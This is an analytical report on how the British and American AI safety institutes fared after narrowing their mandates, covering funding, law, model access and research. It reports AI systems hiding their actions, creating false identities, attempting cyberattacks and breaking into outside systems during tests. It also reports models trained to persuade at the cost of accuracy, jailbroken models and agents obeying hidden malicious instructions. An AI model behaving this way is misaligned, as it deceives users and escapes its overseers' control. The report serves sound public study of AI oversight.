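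By September 2025 the AI Security Institute was no longer taking applications for these grants. Its new programme was the £5 million Challenge Fund, which ministers had opened on 5 March 2025. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* described it as part of the institute's "renewed security focus". The fund would pay for research on protecting critical systems such as energy grids, preventing misuse and keeping humans in control of AI systems that act on their own. But the institute also welcomed proposals on other topics relevant to safe and secure AI, so the terms did not rule out a project on bias.

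In practice the fund also covered harms that involve no attacker. In the summer of 2025 the AI Security Institute described a new Societal Resilience team, which would monitor how people and organisations use AI and advise the government on the risks. Its *Navigating the uncharted* lists four priorities that the team was researching and paying others to research through the Challenge Fund: overreliance on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence, fraud and crime, and instability in financial markets. Of these, only fraud and crime requires bad intent. The team also wanted to monitor AI's effects on jobs, education, health care and justice.

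The UK AI Security Institute had already called this "a new research activity for 2025" in its research agenda, published in May, so at least one part of the work on society began after the change of name. In the agenda, staff fitted it into a security mandate by giving priority to risks that could cause "severe and widespread harm" or threaten national security. A wide range of risks could therefore qualify, including some that did not threaten national security. Staff planned to model developments such as job losses, harm to health from unreliable answers, and the mass production of AI-generated content.

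The team also wanted to focus on sectors where people encounter AI "in ways that they cannot necessarily control or consent to". Someone whose benefits claim was rejected by a biased program fits that description, yet discrimination is not among the listed risks. The team's criteria make this omission hard to explain, and the most likely reason is that Kyle had excluded the subject.

The AI Security Institute still listed human influence and societal resilience among its research areas in June 2026. It has not said how many staff work on them, so their share of the institute's work may have shrunk even as their output grew. Research on whether AI systems do what people intend received more grant money. By February 2026 the Alignment Project, which the institute runs with outside partners, had £27 million and 60 projects.

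### The persuasion studies

The institute's largest published work on society appeared in *Science* on 4 December 2025, ten months after Kyle's announcement, according to the AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?*. Kyle had said the institute's scientists did not look into freedom of speech, but the study was entirely about political opinion.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a preprint by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), describes three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models, and rated the statement again. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. They measured the effect as the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive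 conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

Models told to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's views by 8.3 points, while models told to provide facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6. Giving a model personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points, and a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6.

Training a model specifically to persuade could matter more than its size. Hackenburg and his colleagues built a second model to send whichever of at least 12 possible replies it predicted would change a person's mind most. With this method, a small model that anybody can download became at least as persuasive as a much larger version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team checked 466,769 factual claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A month after the first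 experiment, between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect remained.

The next study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. It is a June 2026 preprint, since revised, and Wagner is one of several authors from the institute. In the first experiment, participants rated one of ten British policy positions, argued about it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

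The human persuaders were 132 ordinary online workers, 87 people who had done best in a tournament of 1,154, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves and were paid for about eight hours of research. Bonuses for the best persuaders went up to £1,000. The AI beat the ordinary workers by 8.2 points, the tournament winners by 5.6 and the debaters by 4.6. In a later experiment it beat 19 professional canvassers by 5.9 points. No individual human beat the AI's average by more than chance would explain.

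To close the gap, the researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After about eight hours with the tool, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas a debater wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to a debater's speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

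In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased them by 6.6 pence.

These effects were large, but most faded. When the team contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were also paid volunteers who agreed to read and reply for about 15 minutes, which few voters would do for a stranger's campaign. The study is therefore good evidence that AI argues better than experts in a long text conversation, but much weaker evidence that it could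 decide an election.

Both papers touch on power concentration, which the institute has no team for. In the 2025 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the danger that powerful actors would control the most persuasive models as a reason for studying model size. In 2026 they went further, writing that influence could pass to rich companies, campaigns and states, or to the developers themselves, who decide which positions their models will argue for. They also wrote that cheap persuasion might instead help small charities and activists. Power concentration was never on the institute's list, but it entered the institute's research through work on manipulation, which was still part of that research in the summer of 2026.

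### Voters and emotional reliance

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute published the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), its first public analysis of trends from two years of testing. The report has a chapter on societal impacts, after chapters on weapons-related science, cyberattacks, safeguards and loss of control. That chapter covers only effects "closely coupled with capability progress", not wider economic or environmental ones. It leaves out bias without explanation. A possible argument for the omission is that bias, unlike skill at hacking, does not grow steadily as models improve.

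The chapter's part on voters included a survey of nearly 2,500 people. It found that 32% of chatbot users had used them to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, equal to about 13% of eligible voters. Staff then ran an experiment comparing people who researched political issues with a chatbot and people who searched the internet. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost the same amount. This is reassuring about ordinary use, where the chatbot answers questions and has not been told to win an argument. The staff acknowledged that other researchers had found AI could strengthen false beliefs.

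Emotional reliance was the chapter's newest subject. In a representative survey of 2,028 British people, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most used a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and few used an app designed for companionship. These figures don't show whether such use is harmful.

To learn about harm, the institute's staff looked at a Reddit forum on AI companions that has more than two million members. During one outage, posts per hour rose to about 30 times the usual level. Many users described anxiety, restlessness, lost sleep or neglected responsibilities. Users of any popular service will complain when it fails, and people who post in a forum about companions are likely to be the most attached to them, but the descriptions of withdrawal are a reason to run better studies. The institute said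 it had also carried out large randomised trials on the effects of human-AI interaction.

This line of work began before the name change. In September 2024, staff published research on whether people want AI to behave like a human. Most respondents thought it should not express emotions and should disclose that it is AI. In June 2026, staff released a benchmark in five languages that measures whether AI systems disclose this when users ask.

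### What the American center published

The American center had less work on societal harms to cut, and its most durable project had focused on security from the start. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the old institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024 with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. Its subjects included nuclear and radiological security, which Lutnick later left off his list of examples. The center kept the taskforce, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

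The center's most prominent publication in the months after June 2025 was an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the center to examine Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points.

NIST published the results on 30 September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Staff tested three models from DeepSeek, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When staff used a common technique to get round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as the American models to obey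 malicious instructions hidden in their tasks, such as to send phishing emails.

These are ordinary security findings, useful to any company considering building a product on DeepSeek. The center also reported that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, and that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. Such figures help American companies sell their products. Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that American AI was far ahead.

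In its political test, the center reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as the American models did. To measure this, evaluators must list narratives and judge which are false. That is easy for some questions, such as whether soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, which is a matter of fact. For others, such as the status of Taiwan, the right answer depends partly on a government's policy. The ratio also gives little indication of how often the models repeated the narratives, though it implies that the American models sometimes did so too.

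The center had thus measured the political content of models' answers for an administration that wanted AI free of ideology. There is a good case for the test, because a state that controls a model's answers could influence millions of foreign users without their knowledge. The same method would work on narratives from any government or party, including American ones, but the center's instructions covered only foreign adversaries, and it included American models for comparison.

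The British institute also tests Chinese models, following Kyle's instruction to examine models wherever they come from, but the results on its blog concern what the models can do. In July 2026 it and the American center published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. That summer the British institute also estimated that two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months. The gap matters for safety because nobody can withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it.

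### The renamed consortium

NIST's consortium of outside organisations dropped "safety" from its name almost a year after the center did. On 29 May 2026, NIST announced that the AI Safety Institute Consortium had become the NIST AI Consortium and would now concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption. It also invited new members.

NIST described this as an expansion, and formally it was. Of the six task groups, one would draft standards for testing AI systems, another would write templates for documenting them, and a third would look for gaps in the science of evaluation. The group closest to the earlier interest in societal harms would help build tools for assessing AI's "risks and impacts" for a NIST programme on that subject. NIST said much of the consortium's earlier work would continue.

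The group on "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations" is a project for intelligence analysts. Despite its name, its listed problems do not include unequal treatment of different groups of people, so it is not evidence that NIST still tests for discrimination.

NIST was restarting the consortium's group on chemical and biological security, so the group must have stopped at some point, but NIST did not say when or why. In July 2026 the agency expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests a wider lull. Biological weapons were on every version of the American list, yet the consortium's work on them lapsed. This weakens the case that a narrow mandate would protect the most important work. The center's own testing of models may have continued during that time, so the lapse shows only that being on the list did not guarantee activity.

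### Where the work on fairness went

When Kyle told Parliament that other programmes dealt with bias, he named the Fairness Innovation Challenge first. The government had opened this competition in October 2023, with up to £400,000 for projects on bias in particular uses of AI, such as recruitment and health care. These projects are worthwhile, and arguably address the harm more directly than testing a general-purpose model would. But ministers had already funded the competition before February 2025, so it could not make up for work that the institute gave up afterwards.

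The government's policy on AI assurance, the other programme in Kyle's letter, developed further. In September 2025 his department published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, a plan to build a market of independent firms that check AI systems, with an £11 million fund for new methods. An assurance firm can test a hiring tool for bias, and an employer worried about being sued has a reason to pay for that. A frontier developer has much less reason to pay for a bias test of a general-purpose model before release, and an outside firm has no special claim to see the model early. The British government kept some support for checking AI products for bias but left nobody in government with the task of checking the most capable models for it.

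In the United States, Lutnick's statement of June 2025 did not mention who, if anyone, would continue the consortium's work on fairness.

On 14 September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights used *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* to call for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Protection from discrimination is a human right in British law, so such a bill would naturally cover biased AI. A regulator could also order companies to change their products, which the institute never could. But ministers are free to refuse the committee's recommendations.

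## Money, law and access to models after the change

The case for a short list of risks was partly a prediction that, if work on bias and misinformation had made the institutes vulnerable, dropping it would make it easier for them to get money, a basis in law and early access to new models. By the start of December 2026, almost two years had passed since the British change and a year and a half since the American one, which is long enough for a rough check of that prediction.

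The table lists the main events for both bodies by year.

| Year | British institute: money and staff | British institute: law and access | American center: money and staff | American center: law and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute; promise of steady funding to 2030 | Policy paper, no statute; promise of early access from companies | New institute inside NIST | Biden's executive order |
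| 2024 | Up to £8.5 million offered for outside research on systemic AI safety | Tests of 16 models; plans for a basis in law | $10 million | Non-binding agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 2025 | Reported budget of £50 million; settlement of £240 million for 2026–30 | No statute; access agreements with the main developers | Threat of mass layoffs, not carried out | Repeal of Biden's order; instruction to make voluntary agreements |
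| 2026 | Over 100 technical staff; extra £120 million | No statute; tests of more than 30 models in all; loss and return of some access | Up to $10 million; departures of staff | No statute; a bill through one House committee; voluntary tests |

### The British budget

The institute had a budget of £50 million when Kyle renamed it in February 2025, according to Cronicaweb's *Keir Starmer elige seguridad de inteligencia artificial sobre preocupaciones de seguridad ‘despierta’*, a Spanish-language report that does not explain the figure. In June the Treasury gave it £240 million in a spending review, which sets departments' budgets for several years at a time. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* lists this as part of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. According to Wired-GOV's *Spending Review 2025* (2025), the £2 billion covers the four financial years from 2026–27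 to 2029–30, so the institute's share comes to about £60 million a year.

If the £50 million figure is right, the budget rose by a fifth in cash terms, though inflation will remove part of that gain by 2030. The Conservative government's founding paper had already promised level funding for the rest of the decade, so the first settlement after the change of name was only somewhat better than the institute could have expected under its old name. This was still a good result, because a new government could easily have dropped its predecessor's promise.

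In October 2026, twenty months after the institute was renamed, the chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for it to test new systems and develop technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover. If ministers spread it over the last three years of the 2025 settlement, the institute's annual budget would rise from about £60 million to about £100 million.

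The security label probably helped the institute get funding. The Treasury listed the institute's money under "AI Security", next to £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for two cyber defence projects, and an institute known for studying unfair hiring tools would have fitted less easily into that list. In Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), Healey calls national security "the first duty of any government".

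But ministers also paid for work on harms that don't involve an attacker. The same package gave £23 million over three years to the AI Economics Institute, which studies how AI affects jobs, productivity and living standards. That is nearly £8 million a year, roughly what Congress gives the whole American center. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the package partly by attacking people who would hand the technology to "the tech barons", according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI*. He evidently thought that voters worried about job losses and powerful companies as well as hackers.

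### The American budget

The American center has changed its name twice, but its budget has not grown. The Center for AI Policy put the American center's funding at $10 million in 2024, and Congress provided up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. In November 2026 the budget was still $10 million, about one-eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

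This funding gap predates the new mandates. ПульсХаб's *Внутри смелого эксперимента Великобритании в области безопасности искусственного интеллекта* (2025), a Russian-language article from the month before Kyle's announcement, put the British institute's public funding at about ten times the American one's. This figure is not strictly comparable with the later one, because it seems to compare Britain's initial £100 million with a single American budget. Still, Britain spent far more than the United States both before and after the two institutes shortened their lists of risks.

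The center's official role grew while its budget stayed the same. In 2025 it gained duties on trade and foreign competitors, and by September 2026 the White House wanted American agencies to test new American models before allied governments did. The main subject the center lost was bias, but it had done little work on that, so the narrower mandate freed little of its small budget for other subjects.

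ABC News reported that OpenAI had joined the calls for more funding for the institute by August 2026. But industry groups had already pressed Congress to fund it in December 2024, under Biden's mandate, so the companies' support did not result from the narrower mandate.

Supporters of the narrowing can answer that they promised protection, not growth. The Trump administration disliked Biden's AI policy and considered deep cuts at NIST, so a flat budget may count as a success. That is a fair reply, but then the American figures cannot confirm the argument either, because a budget of $10 million a year is consistent with both a modest benefit and no benefit.

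### The House bill

On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the center in law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call, and would change the center's name again, to Center for AI Security and Innovation. An authorisation sets the amount Congress expects to spend, but Congress decides the actual sum each year in a separate law.

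Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient" for the center's many responsibilities. He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know how much the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chair, also favoured a larger sum but did not want to "undermine future progress on the bill". The members agreed that the center should exist, but its strongest supporters seem to have doubted that they would still agree if it cost more.

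The unanimous vote is the best American evidence for the narrow mandate. Republicans on a Republican-chaired committee voted to make permanent a body that Biden had created and Ted Cruz had called radical. But in 2024, before the mandate changed, committees in both chambers had also approved bills to establish the institute, and neither became law. The comparison is imperfect because Obernolte had already taken the word "safety" out of his 2024 bill. No bill to establish the center has yet passed both chambers.

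The bill's chances may also depend on matters unrelated to the center's list of risks. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have drafted a broader bill that would give the center a legal basis, set rules for frontier models and override many state AI laws. That bill's effect on state laws might lead some Democrats who like the center to vote against it, and some Republicans with no interest in the center to vote for it.

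### Britain's missing law

British ministers seem to have become less willing to establish the institute in law after they narrowed its mandate. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In November 2024 the institute's staff reported that the new government planned to give it a basis in law. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict regulation, wrote that ministers had promised in their response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan to make it a statutory body. As late as June 2025, lawyers expected the institute to leave the department and become an arm's length body, which has more independence from ministers, according to Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025).

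The next month an MP asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, answered that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems "at the point of use", meaning when someone applies them to a task such as lending or medical diagnosis. In October 2025 a member of the Lords asked about binding regulatory functions, and Baroness Lloyd began her answer with the institute's research on cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. In December, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that more than a year had passed without a bill and proposed the institute as the regulator.

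Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ruth Anderson, a minister, told the Lords that the institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. At the end of November the institute's website still described it as part of the old department. The planned move would bring the institute closer to the head of government, which may help it more than a statute would in the short run, but it is the opposite of the independence lawyers had expected a year earlier.

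Voluntary testing has limits. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that the institute's tests before release "did not prevent Grok's production of over 3 million sexualised images", according to Westminster Brief. Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. She noted that even Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, now wanted mandatory vetting of models. Just before she spoke, a minister had told another MP that the government had taken powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to bring chatbots under rules on illegal content. Parliament had therefore legislated on what chatbots produce but left tests of frontier models voluntary, and the focus on severe security risks had not made ministers readier to regulate those risks.

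*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, November 2026) confirmed that the institute still had no legal power to make a company share a model. It had relied on companies' goodwill since its founding, and that autumn the White House interfered with it.

### The models withheld in September 2026

Access to models had seemed to be the institute's main success. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or DSIT (2026), reported in July that the institute had secured access agreements with the major developers, tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and grown to over 100 technical staff. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a minister told the Lords in June that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release. The institute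 had tested 16 models in its first year and took about another year and a half to pass 30, so the number tested does not show that access improved after the change of name. But each model probably takes longer to test now, because newer models can do more.

The US government had meanwhile begun to control who could use American models. Earlier in 2026 it had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In July, Constantin reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) that the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

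In early September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report with Burnham in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, then wrote to a parliamentary committee about the model. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic had told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had it. De Zoete also said that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

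On 24 September Politico reported the likely reason. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior American official quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* justified the request by saying "they’re American companies" and described it as the policy for every new frontier model. According to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day.

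The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision. In a speech the next day, Narayan said that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name every model it had received. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, which the institute had lacked since at least early September.

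According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan had lobbied for the reversal and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. These reports attribute the institute's return to diplomacy and do not mention its mandate. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country "reliant on someone else’s technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The American position was also changing more generally. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) notes that Trump's new AI task force had just said developers must report security incidents.

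An institute that also studied bias would probably have fared no better, because the White House objected to sharing American models with a foreign government, not to the subjects of the tests. But the episode weakens the hope that a security mandate would get an institute access, since the White House gave security as its reason for delay. A model that can find flaws in software is valuable to a hostile state, so a government that treats AI as a security matter has a motive to keep it even from allies. Washington therefore had more reason to insist on getting access first if it took the risks on the British list seriously.

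The episode is also relevant to the idea that Britain renamed its institute to please Washington. According to Cronicaweb, some people thought in February 2025 that aligning with American priorities on AI could spare Britain from pressure in other areas. The alignment did not protect British access to American AI, whatever its effect on trade.

Some of the institute's work does not need Washington's consent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend that it rely less on privileged access and help build a British market in AI assurance, partly through Inspect, its free software for running tests, which bodies in several countries already use. They acknowledge that this would go beyond the mandate of a security research body and would need "a conscious political decision". They also warn against overstretching the technical staff. Research on how people use chatbots does not need Washington's consent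 either, because staff can do it with models already on sale. With several kinds of work, the institute would have less to lose if Washington pressed American companies to end its early access to their models.

### The letter of November 2026

The British institute has had its greatest political influence so far through its work on loss of control, which remained one of its research priorities throughout. In a Lords debate in January 2026, recorded by Westminster Brief, a minister said the institute was tracking the abilities that "would test the limits of human control".

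On 30 November the institute published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), dated the day before. De Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the institute's two directors, warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. They thought this had come much closer in recent months because AI companies increasingly use AI to develop their next models. They believed that on the current course AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, though they said they were "highly uncertain". According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work for much more capable systems.

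Burnham used the letter the same day before the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other committees and question the prime minister. He said that the world was approaching a tipping point. He had asked the institute to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, and he set out four principles for an international agreement:

- People must be able to control AI systems, notice when they go wrong and step in.
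- Developers must be open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks.
- AI must benefit the public and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Britain was due to lead the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wanted the members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit that November. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The institute was to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

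The letter is strong evidence that the institute has influence, since few research bodies can get a prime minister to repeat their findings to Parliament within a day. But it supports only one version of a narrow mandate, one that includes loss of control. Kyle kept that subject on his list in 2025, while Lutnick left it off his, and Brookings, which favoured a security focus, dismissed the fear. If Kyle had chosen his subjects only to avoid ridicule or partisan dispute, his staff might have had less research behind the warning that Burnham found useful.

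Burnham's response also did not give the institute the powers it lacked. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations. The one bill he promised to pass, on cyber security and resilience, sets rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers, including a duty to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Downing Street did not announce any requirement for frontier developers to submit their models for testing.

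Burnham had reasons besides the letter to give his warning that week. A cyberattack had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and he told MPs the attackers had used AI tools, according to WSOC-TV. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before the hearing. On the day of the hearing, Dario Amodei said Anthropic would delay the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen its safety.

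### Bodies with wider or different remits

Britain and the United States both narrowed their institutes' mandates, so comparing the two cannot show what would have happened to an institute with a broader mandate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that governments in ten other countries have set up similar bodies. Some of these bodies kept the word "safety" in their names.

The European Union's AI Office differs most sharply from the two narrower bodies. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which since August 2026 has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them under the EU's AI Act. The Act defines the systemic risks of the most capable models to include serious effects on public safety and security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The EU thus combined a wide list of risks with legal powers that both narrower bodies lack.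 It could do so because its member states had already agreed to regulate AI, and few of their politicians considered discrimination an improper subject for a regulator.

South Korea included its AI Safety Institute in a general AI law that took effect in January 2026, so an institute can gain a legal basis without dropping "safety" from its name. Other institutes with the same name have not gained much money or power. Canada gave its AI Safety Institute C$50 million over five years when it founded the institute in 2024, less per year than the American center receives. Japan's institute advises and writes guidance but can't compel companies to cooperate. These cases fit the view that an institute's powers depend more on its country's general attitude to regulation than on the list of risks it covers.

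Britain's AI Security Institute has kept working with its counterparts abroad since it replaced "safety" with "security" in its name. It deepened its partnership with Australia's AI Safety Institute in May 2026 and issued a joint statement with Germany in June. The international network that links these bodies also dropped "safety" from its name. Its members had resisted a British and American proposal to rename it, but in December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members apparently found it easier to agree on methods than on which harms to prevent.

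### Other explanations for the gains

The British institute's best results came in the second half of 2026, when several other things had changed.

The most obvious alternative explanation for the extra funding is serious AI incidents. During tests in 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems, and an OpenAI model hacked an Australian government health website. On 22 October governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects these events with the extra £120 million that the Treasury announced two days later. The PHP emergency came too late to explain that money, since officials settle most of a Budget well before they announce it. But the summer's incidents came early enough, and changing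 the institute's name could not have caused the same alarm.

More capable models also made the institute's findings harder to ignore. When Rishi Sunak announced it in 2023, critics said it might slow innovation or repeat work companies already did. By August 2026, according to Eastern Eye, its tests had found AI systems attempting cyberattacks, creating false identities and hiding their actions without being told to. The institute had studied loss of control and cyberattacks since its founding, so it would probably have made these findings under the 2023 mandate too, unless work on societal harms had taken staff away from this research.

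Industry also helped. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the British technology trade association techUK, says the association had asked for more money for the institute in its submission to the Treasury. OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million in model credits for the new biosecurity laboratory in the same package. The companies the institute tests were thus close to the government that pays for it. In September, Onwurah asked ministers how they had assessed the conflict of interest when Matt Clifford took a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious research.

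Finally, Britain changed its prime minister. Burnham moved the institute towards his own office, gave the AI minister the right to attend Cabinet and made AI safety a theme of his foreign policy. The dates do not show how much of the £120 million reflects his own priorities and how much any prime minister would have spent after that summer's events.

Comparison with the American center helps a little in separating these causes. The center faced the same incidents and the same models, which came from American companies. It had industry's support and focused even more on security threats from abroad, yet its budget had not risen by November. Trump, unlike Burnham, dismissed the need for guardrails, writing in September that the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president. The head of government's view of AI risk therefore explains the difference between the two budgets better than the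 mandates do, although Congress, which sets the American budget, may still raise it.

Comparing the two bodies before and after the change can test claims that a narrow mandate is enough to secure money, a basis in law or access to models, because a single clear failure refutes such a claim. If a narrow mandate were enough, the American center would have more money, and both bodies would probably have a basis in law by now. A narrow mandate did not guarantee access to models either, since the White House interrupted British access in September 2026.

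The weaker claim, that narrowing improved the institutes' chances, is much harder to test. Someone might, for example, think it equally likely that the mandate mattered a great deal to the American center's survival or that it did not matter at all. Suppose that if it mattered, a narrow center had a 90% chance of surviving under Trump and a wide one a 40% chance, and that if it did not, any center had a 70% chance. The center's survival then raises the probability that the mandate mattered only from 50% to 56%, because 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7) is about 0.56. The increase is small because survival was likely either way. The fate of a center that kept fairness in its mandate through 2025 would be more informative, but Trump's government did not run one.

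## Political control of the American center since 2025

Supporters of a narrow mandate also expected it to keep politics out of the institutes' work. By early 2026 the American center was doing little that opponents of "woke" AI could object to. In slides dated 27 March, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for it: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, making the use of American AI secure, and protecting that AI from adversaries. Republicans had not complained about any of these subjects. Yet over the next eight months the White House forced out a director, told the center to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, and tightened control over its managers.

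### Three heads in four months

Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became the center's director in April 2026 and lasted four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising where he had worked. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* explains that the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company in February for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

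This account of the dismissal comes from press reports, and members of Congress were still asking for an official reason in August. Barring Burns from decisions about Anthropic would have addressed the reasonable concern about letting someone judge a former employer's models. Nobody reported any objection to what the center studied, so studying fewer risks could not have saved his job.

Chris Fall took over the center soon afterwards. He had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and earlier worked at the Office of Naval Research. His resignation became public on 20 July, after three months in the job, and the administration did not disclose the reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. The center still had no permanent head in November.

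### The halt in publication

The Commerce Department announced on 5 May that Google, xAI and Microsoft would let the center test their new models before release. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found that the announcement had disappeared from the department's website within a week. The department did not explain why. A Wall Street Journal article of 9 June, reprinted in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reported that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order.

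Trump signed that order on 2 June. In it he told the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. They would also decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered". The NSA director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, according to *CAISI Letter* (Budd 2026). Companies could voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before their planned release to other partners.

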